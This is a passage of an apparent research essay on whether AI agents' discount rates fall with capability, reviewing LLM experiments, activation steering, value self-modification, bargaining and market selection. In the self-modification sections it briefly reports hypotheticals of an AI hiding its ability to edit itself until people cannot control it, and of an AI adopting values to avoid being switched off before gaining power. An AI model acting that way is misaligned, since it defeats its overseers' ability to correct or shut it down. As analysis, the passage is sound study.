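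An agent that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Measuring the position five times as accurately therefore lets a player predict only one more bounce. But a player with good reflexes can keep the ball in play without knowing where it will be ten bounces later. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

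Chaos prevents an agent from telling which of today's actions will lead to a better result, but it doesn't by itself make later outcomes less valuable. An agent that knows the odds of rain can still value next June's picnic correctly. But if two actions will both affect the weather in 2050 in ways it can't predict, those effects give it no reason to prefer either action, however much it cares about 2050.

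External catastrophes are a more direct source of discounting. Growiec and Prettner mention asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as background risks of human extinction, and either could also destroy the power stations and factories that an AI system needs. A sufficiently capable agent might deflect an asteroid, or keep copies on other planets so that no single eruption could destroy them all. But it could not protect itself against a danger it had no way of discovering, and protection against very rare events might use more resources than it was worth.

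The separation thesis therefore needs a weaker premise about capability. Let h* be the hazard that remains after an agent has taken every precaution it considers worthwhile. If the agent keeps its values and becomes better at judging outcomes and dangers, its discount rate for outcomes will tend towards δ + h*. The rate may fall towards that figure as the agent removes threats and stops making poor forecasts, or rise towards it as the agent discovers threats it had overlooked. For example, suppose an agent with a δ of 2 percent a year wrongly believes that it faces no hazard. If it then discovers an unavoidable hazard of 1 percent a year, its discount rate will rise from 2 to 3 percent.

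## What experiments on language models show

Researchers can ask a language model how long it would wait for a reward. The answers are hard to interpret because language models first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, and then learn to act as helpful assistants. A patient answer might reflect what the model values, what it believes about the offer, or how people usually answer such questions.

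### More impatient than people, then less

The first results made models look very impatient. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked nine models to choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. They first checked that each model's answers made basic sense, for example that it preferred some money to none and valued a payment less the later it came. Only three models passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in the older psychology experiment that the study copied.

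In 2026 Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues reported the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave four models a 27-question questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one days or months later. The score is an estimate of k per day, where k is the hyperbolic discount parameter.

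| Who answered | k per day | Delay at which a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

The two Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, were less patient in a second test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the later sum in each of the same 27 questions until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B's k averaged 0.076, about thirty times its questionnaire score and nearly six times the figure for people. Qwen3-8B's k averaged 0.084, although it had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

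Some answers were hard to explain by any discount rate. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, it mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait, then chose $31 today over $620 in a week. A hyperbolic discounter would need a discount rate (k) of more than 2.7 per day to make that choice. In another test, the model played a heroin patient and chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum rose to $925, it chose to wait, but its written reasoning was almost the same and still supported taking the money now.

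These results therefore don't show that models became patient between 2024 and 2026, because the two studies used different models, sums, delays and groups of people. A change of method was enough to make the Qwen models less patient than people instead of more patient, so neither number is good evidence of a settled value.

### A hyperbolic curve is not a low discount rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the way models discount delayed money changes with capability. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum of $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. For example, a model that values $2,000 in a year as much as $1,000 now gives money a year away a weight of 0.5.

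They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to each model's weights, leaving out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but a hyperbolic discount curve doesn't show this. A hyperbolic agent with a k of 1 per year gives a payment five years away a weight of 0.17, while an exponential agent with a rate of 2 percent per year gives it 0.90. Hyperbolic discounting favours the distant future only by comparison with an exponential curve that starts at the same rate. The trend they report is in how well the hyperbolic curve fits, not in k, so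 it doesn't establish whether more capable models discount more or less.

Enke and colleagues found that people's answers were more hyperbolic when they had trouble with the calculation. More capable models presumably calculate better, yet their answers were closer to hyperbolic, so calculation mistakes are probably not the cause in models.

The models may have learned the hyperbolic curve from their training text, which contains both human choices and textbook descriptions of those choices. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data also explains why models' preferences on many other subjects become more alike as the models get larger. The curve could also come from a model's uncertainty about how likely the payer is to default, which Sozou's argument shows can produce hyperbolic discounting without any time preference. Both explanations fit the data as well as a hyperbolic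 time preference does.

### Whether the models take the delay into account

We can interpret a model's discount rate only if its answers depend on delay in a sensible way. If a 20 percent premium is just enough to make someone wait a month, they should want at least that premium to wait six months. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested this with sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days, and used the answers to estimate how likely each model was to wait at every combination of delay and premium.

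Most of the models failed. Qwen3-4B's estimates implied that it required a smaller premium for a longer wait, even when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, since its answers implied a larger premium for a longer wait, as expected, with or without written reasoning.

Qwen3-4B had trouble with delay, but it could make other kinds of trade-offs. When it reasoned before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds, it almost always took whichever was worth more on average. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to maximise expected money even without being told to. This tendency makes patient answers ambiguous, because a model that always picks the larger sum will appear to have a discount rate of zero even if it has ignored the dates.

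Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested a different skill, respecting a deadline. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts named a date by which the money had to be useful. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment could arrive in time.

The best models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the six-month payment in nearly all of these cases. A version of Qwen3-4B did so only about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a rule of thumb, "short-term if the deadline is under ten years", but that rule is also correct when the larger payment takes exactly ten years to arrive. They have better evidence that some of the smaller Claude models relied on a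 rule of thumb, because those models' answers depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

The prompts with a deadline don't measure a discount rate, since even a perfectly patient agent has no use for money that arrives too late. The prompts without a deadline come closer. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 88 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it every time it was listed second but only 23 percent of the time when it was listed first, so its overall figure of 62 percent is weak evidence of how patient it is.

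Choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months implies only that an agent discounts money by less than about 17 percent a year. If the later payment is $500,000, the limit is about 34 percent. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 payment 62.5 percent of the time and always waited for $300,000 or more, so its rate for money may be fairly close to 17 percent, although the 62.5 percent figure combines eight ways of framing the question. A model with a rate of 2 percent would also have chosen the later payment just as readily as one with a rate of 10 percent.

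### Answering in character

A model's apparent patience can change with the role it is given. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer the questionnaire as heroin patients, the discount rate k rose by a factor of about 1.6. The human groups differed by a factor of about 1.9. The models must have learned from text how heroin patients choose, or how they are thought to choose.

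The imitation was also unreliable. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions, explaining that waiting would help with recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models instructions such as "be future-oriented", "be present-oriented" or "you are a finance minister". The models then chose between sums of up to 20 cents. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their answers strongly in the direction of the instructions, and GPT-4o changed its answers in the opposite direction. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and others answered almost at random.

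A model that becomes patient when told to be future-oriented has followed an instruction, which is little evidence of what it valued beforehand. The two responsive models also chose patiently when told to act as an AI, but they may have been playing the part of an AI as they understood it. The choices also measured patience only coarsely. Waiting four weeks to turn 19 cents into 20 is a return of about 95 percent a year, so even a very impatient agent should wait.

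One of these prompts came close to testing whether beliefs about risk change the models' choices. It described a national disaster with scarce resources and an uncertain future, and the two responsive models then preferred earlier payment, as an agent that discounts for risk would. But scarcity also makes money more useful now. Imitation could explain the result too, because the prompt told the model to forget that it was an AI and answer as a human being, and Mazyaki and colleagues compare the result to people's behaviour under stress.

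*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In each run, copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided each simulated minute whether to eat the marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting to get 2 points after about 20 minutes. Across 19,200 runs, 76 percent waited until the end.

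In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. Models were also more likely to eat when they could see what other agents did, and when they had to question themselves before deciding. When Manakina and colleagues removed the instructions about age and craving, almost every agent waited.

An exponential discounter would wait for the 2 points if its discount factor γ were above about 0.965 per simulated minute, so near-universal waiting puts an upper limit on impatience but doesn't show that it is zero. A simulated "minute" is also just another message, so no time has to pass for the model.

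Discounting also can't explain about half of the failures to wait. About 12.5 percent of the agents ate at the start, and another 11.6 percent chose to wait but ate later. If an agent applies the same exponential or hyperbolic discount function each minute, the 2 points become more attractive as the end approaches, so an agent that was willing to wait at first should have stayed willing. The later eaters may have been responding to their roles or to the other agents, or their answers may have varied at random.

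### Steering a model's patience

Researchers can also make a model more or less patient by steering it, which means changing its activations while it answers. Activations are the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers compare the activations for many short-term and long-term answers, and the difference gives a direction associated with time. They then add this direction to the model's activations or subtract it.

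Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B and asked it whether a user should take one sum now or a larger one after a delay of an hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large, on average across the delays, before the model recommended waiting. Strong steering towards the short term raised this to 8.34 times, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year delay, the required sum was more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. Steering equally hard in a random direction had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

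Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B toward long-term answers and raised the odds of one by a factor of about 3.4. An increase of that size would move a model from choosing the long-term answer 50 percent of the time to choosing it 77 percent of the time. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. The layer where they could most accurately detect whether an answer was short-term or long-term was not among the layers where steering worked best. Finding information about time in a model therefore doesn't establish that the information controls its choices.

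These experiments show that one model, with the same training and the same facts, can recommend either patience or impatience. This fits the separation thesis. But patience and planning skill were not completely independent. Mráz and Shenk also found that steering the model towards the short term made it worse at planning trips, as did the strongest steering towards the long term.

It is also unclear what the steering changed. The short-term answers used to find the direction described things like what a team could deliver in 30 days, and the long-term ones described where it wanted to be in ten years. Mráz and Shenk warn that such answers may differ in urgency and abstraction as well as in time horizon. Adding the direction might make a model treat a task as less urgent, or raise its estimate of the probability that a later payment will arrive, without changing any time preference. Researchers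 could check the second possibility by asking the steered model how likely the payment is. If steering raises this estimate along with the model's patience, it has changed at least one belief.

### What a falling discount rate would mean

Even if a careful study of many models found that more capable ones discounted money less, that would not show that capability lowers δ, the rate of pure time preference.

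The first difficulty is the use of money, which people can borrow and invest. Someone who can borrow and invest at 5 percent should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, whatever their δ. Ross and colleagues note that the rational discount rate for money depends on interest rates, and a model with more knowledge of economics may estimate those rates more accurately.

A better-informed model might also assign a higher or lower probability to being paid. If it took an offer of money in five years literally, it would have to account for the chance that it would no longer be in service by then.

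Experiments often leave unclear who is supposed to receive the money. Mazeika and colleagues described sums that "you" receive, but a model normally has no bank account and nothing to buy. Mráz and Shenk's prompt asked for advice, so a good assistant should have considered the user's preferences and not its own. Whether a model chooses or advises can affect the results. In tests of attitudes to risk and loss, Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when it played a teenager or a pensioner than when it advised one.

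*EconEvals* (2025) tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025 on buying supplies, assigning workers and setting prices, and found that newer models generally scored higher. A model that gets better at the calculations these tasks require may give different answers about delayed money even if its values stay the same. Its answers may also change because it gets better at working out what the experimenter expects, or at imitating a particular kind of person.

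The table gives four explanations for the same imaginary result, in which a small model discounts money at 20 percent a year and a larger one at 7 percent.

| Explanation | Small model, 20% | Larger model, 7% | Change in δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The larger model trusts the payer more | δ of 5%, doubt of 15% | δ of 5%, doubt of 2% | None |
| The larger model cares more about later outcomes | δ of 18%, doubt of 2% | δ of 5%, doubt of 2% | Falls |
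| Growing trust hides growing impatience | δ of 1%, doubt of 19% | δ of 4%, doubt of 3% | Rises |
| Each model uses the interest rate it thinks applies | Assumes 20% | Assumes 7% | Unknown |

Adding more models to the trend would not help to choose between these explanations. It would not help even if the discount rate stayed constant as models improved, because a fall in doubt could cancel out a rise in δ. To measure δ, an experimenter has to control the other causes of discounting within each model.

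### Varying risk and delay separately

No published study appears to have varied the stated risk and the delay independently in the same set of choices. Tak and colleagues tested the same models on both stated odds and delays, but in separate tasks.

A better experiment would replace money with an outcome that nobody can invest. For example, a model could choose between preventing 100 cases of a painful illness this year and a larger number in twenty years. The experimenter would state that the illness will be equally bad at both dates and that the choice has no other effects. The experimenter would vary the delay from one year to fifty and test several stated chances of success at each delay, including 100 percent. The number of later cases at which the model became indifferent would give the weight for that delay and chance of success.

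The model may doubt what it is told, so the experimenter could let it act in a simulated world with its own calendar, where it observes many promised outcomes occurring on time. The table shows the weights that three agents would give to an outcome twenty years away.

| Agent | Told 100% chance | Told 67% chance | Told 100% chance, after seeing promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ of 2%, believes what it is told | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
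| δ of zero, believes what it is told | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| δ of zero, adds 2% a year for its own doubts | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

An impatient agent and one that doubts promises will be kept give identical answers until they have seen promises kept. Varying the stated risk would therefore not distinguish them without also showing them kept promises, which is a version of the test that sets the hazard to zero.

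The experiment would also need controls for mistakes and imitation. Questions with the same arithmetic but no delay, like those that Enke and colleagues gave to people, would show how much of the apparent discounting was miscalculation. Swapping the order of the options would show whether a model picks whichever comes first. To test for imitation, the experimenter could ask the model to predict how an average person would answer, then change the description of the person and check whether the model's own answers change with its prediction.

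Experiments that ask about illness instead of money give the model something else to imitate. Many philosophers have written that a person's suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and a model trained on their work may repeat that view. Choices that affect a task the model is already pursuing would be better evidence than its stated opinions. For instance, an agent might have to give up ten finished units of its task now to get twelve after a hundred more steps, with no other use for the units or the time.

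To learn how capability affects the result, researchers could make a model more capable without retraining it, by giving it a calculator, a reliable forecasting tool and accurate records of which promises people had kept. They could then repeat the same choices. If the model still gave weights below 1 to outcomes that were certain to occur, and those weights fell as the delay grew, that would be evidence of pure time preference. Repeating the test on successive versions of a model during training would show whether the training that improved its skills had also changed its δ.

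## Whether pure time preference survives self-modification, bargaining and competition

Processes other than training could also change an agent's δ. An agent might rewrite its own values, alter them to get better treatment from others, or lose its resources to more patient rivals. Any of these could happen without new evidence or an argument that time preference is a mistake.

### Why an exponential discounter would leave itself alone

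An agent that can edit its own values has to judge each possible edit by the values it has now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers making thumbtacks its goal instead. It will choose the goal that it expects to lead to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the old one.

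By the same reasoning, an agent with a constant δ has reason to keep it. Suppose an agent with a δ of 5 percent a year knows that in a year it will have to choose between 7 units of value at once and 10 units ten years later. Discounted to today, the 7 units are worth 6.66 and the 10 units are worth 5.77. If the agent left its values alone, its future self would take the 7 units, as the agent now prefers. If it made itself perfectly patient, its future self would wait for the 10, and the agent would lose 0.89 units by its present values. Better forecasting would help the agent see this loss but would not remove it.

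### A preference reversal and its repair

A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to edit itself. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will be able to choose between 16 units that day and 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it will prefer the 16.

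If the agent can edit its values on Monday, it can change the weight it gives to a day t days ahead to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday m is 1, so the agent still weights Tuesday by 1/2 and Wednesday by 1/3, as it did on Monday.

| When the agent compares the rewards | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait |
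| Tuesday, with its values unedited | 16 | 15 | Take the 16 |
| Tuesday, after the edit on Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait |

On Monday the agent would give up as many as 2 units for this edit. The edit stops the agent from restarting its discount function each morning, but it doesn't make Monday's agent any more patient.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, argues that preference reversals come from restarting the discount schedule as time passes, not from its hyperbolic shape. He imagines planning for his eight-year-old daughter with a discount rate of 10 percent for each year up to 2015 and 5 percent after that, because he expects her to become less impatient. He can keep to this plan because each rate is tied to calendar years. He would want to reverse his plans only if, every year, he applied 10 percent to the next seven years and 5 percent to the years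 after them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent that can use a different set of weights at each date will keep its plans in every possible environment only if each later set is a scaled copy of the original. The unedited agent breaks this rule. On Monday it gives Tuesday 1.5 times as much weight as Wednesday, but on Tuesday it gives Tuesday twice as much. It will therefore change its mind whenever Wednesday's reward is between 1.5 and 2 times as large as Tuesday's. Wednesday's reward of 30 is in this range, at 1.875 times Tuesday's 16.

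The economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that an agent whose weights depend only on delay can be time-consistent only if it discounts exponentially. This special case follows from the general rule because moving every date one day closer must multiply all the weights by the same number. If an agent's weights are tied to calendar dates instead, many other weightings are time-consistent. The agent could care equally about every day until the end of 2099 and not at all about any later day, and it would never abandon a plan.

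An agent that can foresee its preference reversals and edit its values has a reason to remove the reversals, whether its discounting is steep or shallow. That reason is weak if the reversals are minor. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose discount weights shift only slightly over time, for example because of rounding errors, loses little by its original standard.

### What the repaired agent is like later

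The edit makes the agent more patient later, but not on Monday. On Monday, waiting one day halves the value of an immediate reward. After 99 days, the same wait reduces the value by only about 1 percent for the edited agent. Its discount rate declines exactly as it would if the agent were uncertain about its hazard rate and lowered its estimate as it survived. Someone who first observed the agent in its fourth month might conclude that it had become less impatient over time, even though it was still using the weights it chose on the first day.

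How patient such an agent becomes depends on how it originally compared distant dates with one another. Economists often use a simpler function than the hyperbola, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the weight of every future reward by one extra factor. In Rasmusen's example, an agent weights a reward t years away by 0.8 × 0.96^t, or 0.77 for next year and 0.74 for the year after. If this agent fixed its weights to calendar dates, it would lose its extra preference for the present after a year but would continue to discount by 4 percent a year forever.

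A commenter on an internet forum described an agent that gives full weight to the next year, half weight to the 99 years after that and no weight to anything later. The agent would want to edit its values so that these periods were always counted from the date of the edit, rather than from the current moment. This would make its preferences consistent over time, but after a century it would no longer care about anything that happened.

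### Living with the conflict

An agent that doesn't repair its preferences can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. It can collect a reward once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. At each step it plans to collect the larger reward at the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a γ of 0.9 would wait two steps and take 3/4.

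The short-sighted agent gets nothing because it wrongly expects its future self to carry out the plan. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows how its preferences will change and treats its future selves as other players in a game. Suppose its self at step 2 expects the self at step 3 to wait until step 4. The self at step 2 cares about nothing beyond step 3, so it collects 2/3 immediately. The self at step 1 foresees this and is happy to wait. The agent's preferences still conflict, but it gets the outcome its first self wanted.

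An agent that understands the conflict can still lose out because of it. In another of their examples, the first self's favourite plan is worth 9 units to it, but the second self would abandon that plan for one worth only 5 to the first. The first self therefore chooses a safe option worth 8, and would give up as much as 1 unit to bind the second self to the favourite plan.

*Against discount rates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the conflict as a war between selves. An agent pays a dollar in 2008 to secure one option over another, then pays a second dollar in 2009 to reverse the decision. A commenter replied that selves with different goals need not fight, just as people with different tastes need not. They can bargain, or get a third party to enforce a commitment. If the self in 2009 can reverse the decision, the self in 2008 should foresee this and keep its dollar. So a capable agent could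 manage its inconsistency without editing its values, though a self that has already got what it bargained for may need some further reason to keep its side of the bargain.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might not make the edit. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its values, or it may dislike changing them. It may be able to bind its future self in other ways, such as leaving that self with fewer resources or less information. It might also hide its ability to edit itself until people could no longer control it, or it might be too busy gathering resources.

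Their oddest reason is that the edited agent needs to know how much time has passed since the edit, but clocks moving at very different speeds measure different amounts of time. Suppose the agent sends a copy of itself on a fast journey, and the copy returns having aged 9 days while the original has aged 99. A one-day wait now reduces a reward's value by about 1 percent for the original and about 9 percent for the copy, so two agents that began with identical values will disagree about how to use their resources.

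### Whether patience is worth adopting for a bargain

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may sometimes want to change its values because of how others will respond. The change has to leave it better off by its old values. This usually requires that the agent care how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its values. The agent sometimes has to change its values and not just its behavior, because others may respond to the values themselves. In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hated receiving less than $80 could probably get $80. But if both agents had made this change, both would get nothing.

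Patience, which is not among their examples, could also help an agent in bargaining. Suppose an AI system and Alice have to divide $100. Alice makes an offer now, and if the system refuses it, a year later the system makes a final offer that leaves her almost nothing. If the system gives money a year away a weight of 0.5 relative to money now, it will accept $50 today. If the weight is 0.95 and Alice can see this, she has to offer $95.

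Whether this gives the system a reason to become patient depends on what its patient self would do with the money. If it can earn 10 percent a year, the patient self will invest. After ten years the $95 will have grown to $246, which the original system values at 24 cents. By its original values, the system would have done much better to take $50 and spend it.

A narrower change would suit the system better. It could give itself a strong dislike of accepting less than $95, or become patient only until Alice has made her offer. A temporary change is enough because Alice only needs to believe that the system would refuse a low offer today.

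A temporary change is less useful to an agent that wants others to rely on its promises. Suppose it can gain 10 units now by betraying a partner, but would then lose cooperation worth 1 unit a year forever. At a δ of 5 percent, the cooperation is worth 20 units, so the agent stays loyal. At 20 percent, it is worth 5, so the agent betrays its partner. A partner who could see the agent's δ would trust it only if δ were below 10 percent, and would want to know that δ wasn't about to rise again. Miller and colleagues expect others to fear that an agent that has changed its values will change them back, and to look for hard-to-fake evidence of the change. But an impatient agent could also win trust without changing its δ, by giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises.

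Impatience also has advantages in bargaining. An agent with a δ of 20 percent gives a harm thirty years away a weight of about 0.0025, so others can't gain much by threatening it with such a harm. Bargaining therefore gives agents no general reason to become more patient.

More impatient agents have less reason to become patient. Suppose a reputation for patience would bring an agent 1 unit a year, starting in ten years. This is worth about 41 units now to an agent with a δ of 2 percent, but only about 0.013 to one with a δ of 50 percent.

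If an agent lowers its δ to get a better deal, the new rate is still a pure time preference, even though the agent adopted it for instrumental reasons. The rate will apply even when the agent is certain of an outcome and has no one left to bargain with. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that gives weight to human welfare so that its makers won't switch it off. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but no longer wants to. An agent that only acted patiently during negotiations, without changing its δ, would go back to its old choices afterwards.

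This complicates the assumption that an agent keeps its values as it becomes more capable. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in at least one environment, and the strong version holds that it is possible in every environment. A smarter agent will probably understand bargaining better and adjust its values accordingly, which counts against the strong version. But an agent far more powerful than everyone else has little need to please anyone. Greater capability could therefore give an agent a reason to change its δ while it has rivals of similar strength, but remove that reason once it far surpasses them.

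Fierce competition could force much larger changes. Miller and colleagues consider a world in which many AI systems need the same scarce resources, have the same technology, cannot agree to limit their rivalry, and die if they fall slightly behind. They argue that each survivor would end up valuing almost only what helped it influence other systems. If visible patience helped with this, steep time preferences would disappear from such a world, partly because some agents changed their values and partly because others died.

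### Ramsey's conjecture

Competition can favour patient agents even if no agent changes its values. Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by conjecturing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

Suppose one household has a δ of 2 percent, another has a δ of 5 percent, and both live forever. The patient household keeps saving as long as savings earn more than 2 percent, and the growing stock of capital pushes the return down. When the return reaches 2 percent, the patient household keeps its wealth constant. The other household discounts at 5 percent, so it spends its savings rather than hold them at a 2 percent return.

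*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes how economists made the conjecture precise. In 1980 Robert Becker studied an economy in which households cannot borrow, and showed that if it settles into a constant state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. At about the same time, Truman Bewley showed that without the limit on borrowing, the consumption of the less patient households falls to zero after a finite time, because they can spend their future wages in advance and eventually have none left.

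Whether an economy without borrowing ever reaches Becker's constant state can depend on whether time is modelled as discrete or continuous. In discrete time, the economy may cycle or behave chaotically, and in some examples impatient households never permanently run out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that in continuous time, the most patient household always owns all the capital from some date onwards.

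The result can also change when new agents keep joining the economy with no wealth. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that in some cases the most patient agents still own all the capital, but in others less patient agents keep some of it. An economy in which companies regularly launch new AI systems might resemble their model more than Ramsey's.

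### Patience against accuracy

Ramsey's households differ in patience, but they all foresee the future perfectly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders who also differ in their beliefs. They give each trader a survival index:

s = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor per period, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. I is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible events, where p is an event's true probability and q is the probability the trader gives it. It is zero when the trader's beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption tends to zero.

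Both terms come from how traders use their wealth. A trader with a higher discount factor saves more of it. A trader with more accurate beliefs bets more on the events that happen most often, so its savings grow faster on average.

Suppose one trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and exact beliefs, and another has a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.02 in its beliefs. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 40 percent of the time has roughly that error.

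| | Discount factor | log β | Belief error I | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | 0.98 | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Patient trader | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.02 | −0.0301 |

The accurate trader survives and the more patient one vanishes. The patient trader would have won if its error had been below about 0.010, which in the coin example means a belief of at least 43 percent. The process is slow. If each trader's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, the accurate trader's consumption grows relative to the other's by only about 1 percent per period on average, so a run of luck could easily outweigh this advantage over the first hundred periods.

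The result depends on strong assumptions about the market. Traders live for ever and maximise expected discounted utility, and a little consumption is extremely valuable to anyone who has almost none. The total supply of goods stays within fixed limits, and every trader assigns a nonzero probability to anything that can happen. Markets must also be complete, so that traders can buy a claim that pays out only in a particular state of the world. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect whether its index is high enough.

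The result may fail if the supply of goods grows too quickly. It can also fail if markets are incomplete, as Blume and Easley show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In one such case, a trader that is far too optimistic saves too much and so comes to dominate the market. Even in complete markets, a trader that ties for the highest index may vanish if there are more than three possible states and its beliefs lie between those of the other leading traders.

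If all the traders learn the truth, their belief errors shrink to zero and any difference in their discount factors determines who survives. Greater capability could therefore make a market select more strongly for patience, by removing differences in the accuracy of traders' beliefs. But this selection depends on how much an agent saves, whatever its reasons. An agent that cares fully about the future but greatly exaggerates its risk of destruction will save too little and lose ground, just as an agent with a high δ would.

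### Changed agents and changed populations

Suppose two AI systems each own half of an economy's wealth, and have δs of 2 percent and 5 percent. Their wealth-weighted average δ is 3.5 percent. If the more patient system later owns 90 percent of the wealth, the average falls to 2.3 percent, although neither system has changed its values. A researcher who looked only at the richest systems at each date might conclude that growing capability had made them patient. To check whether it had, the researcher would have to follow individual systems over time.

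Developers could produce the same pattern by keeping the systems that plan furthest ahead and retiring the rest. If they retrained an impatient system instead, its values might change, but the training would cause the change, not the system's growing competence.

The impatient system has made no mistake by its own standards. It consumed more in the early years, as it wanted, and became poor in later years, which it cared about less. If it foresaw its ruin in 500 years, it would weight that outcome at about one in 70 billion, so the prospect would give it almost no reason to become more patient.
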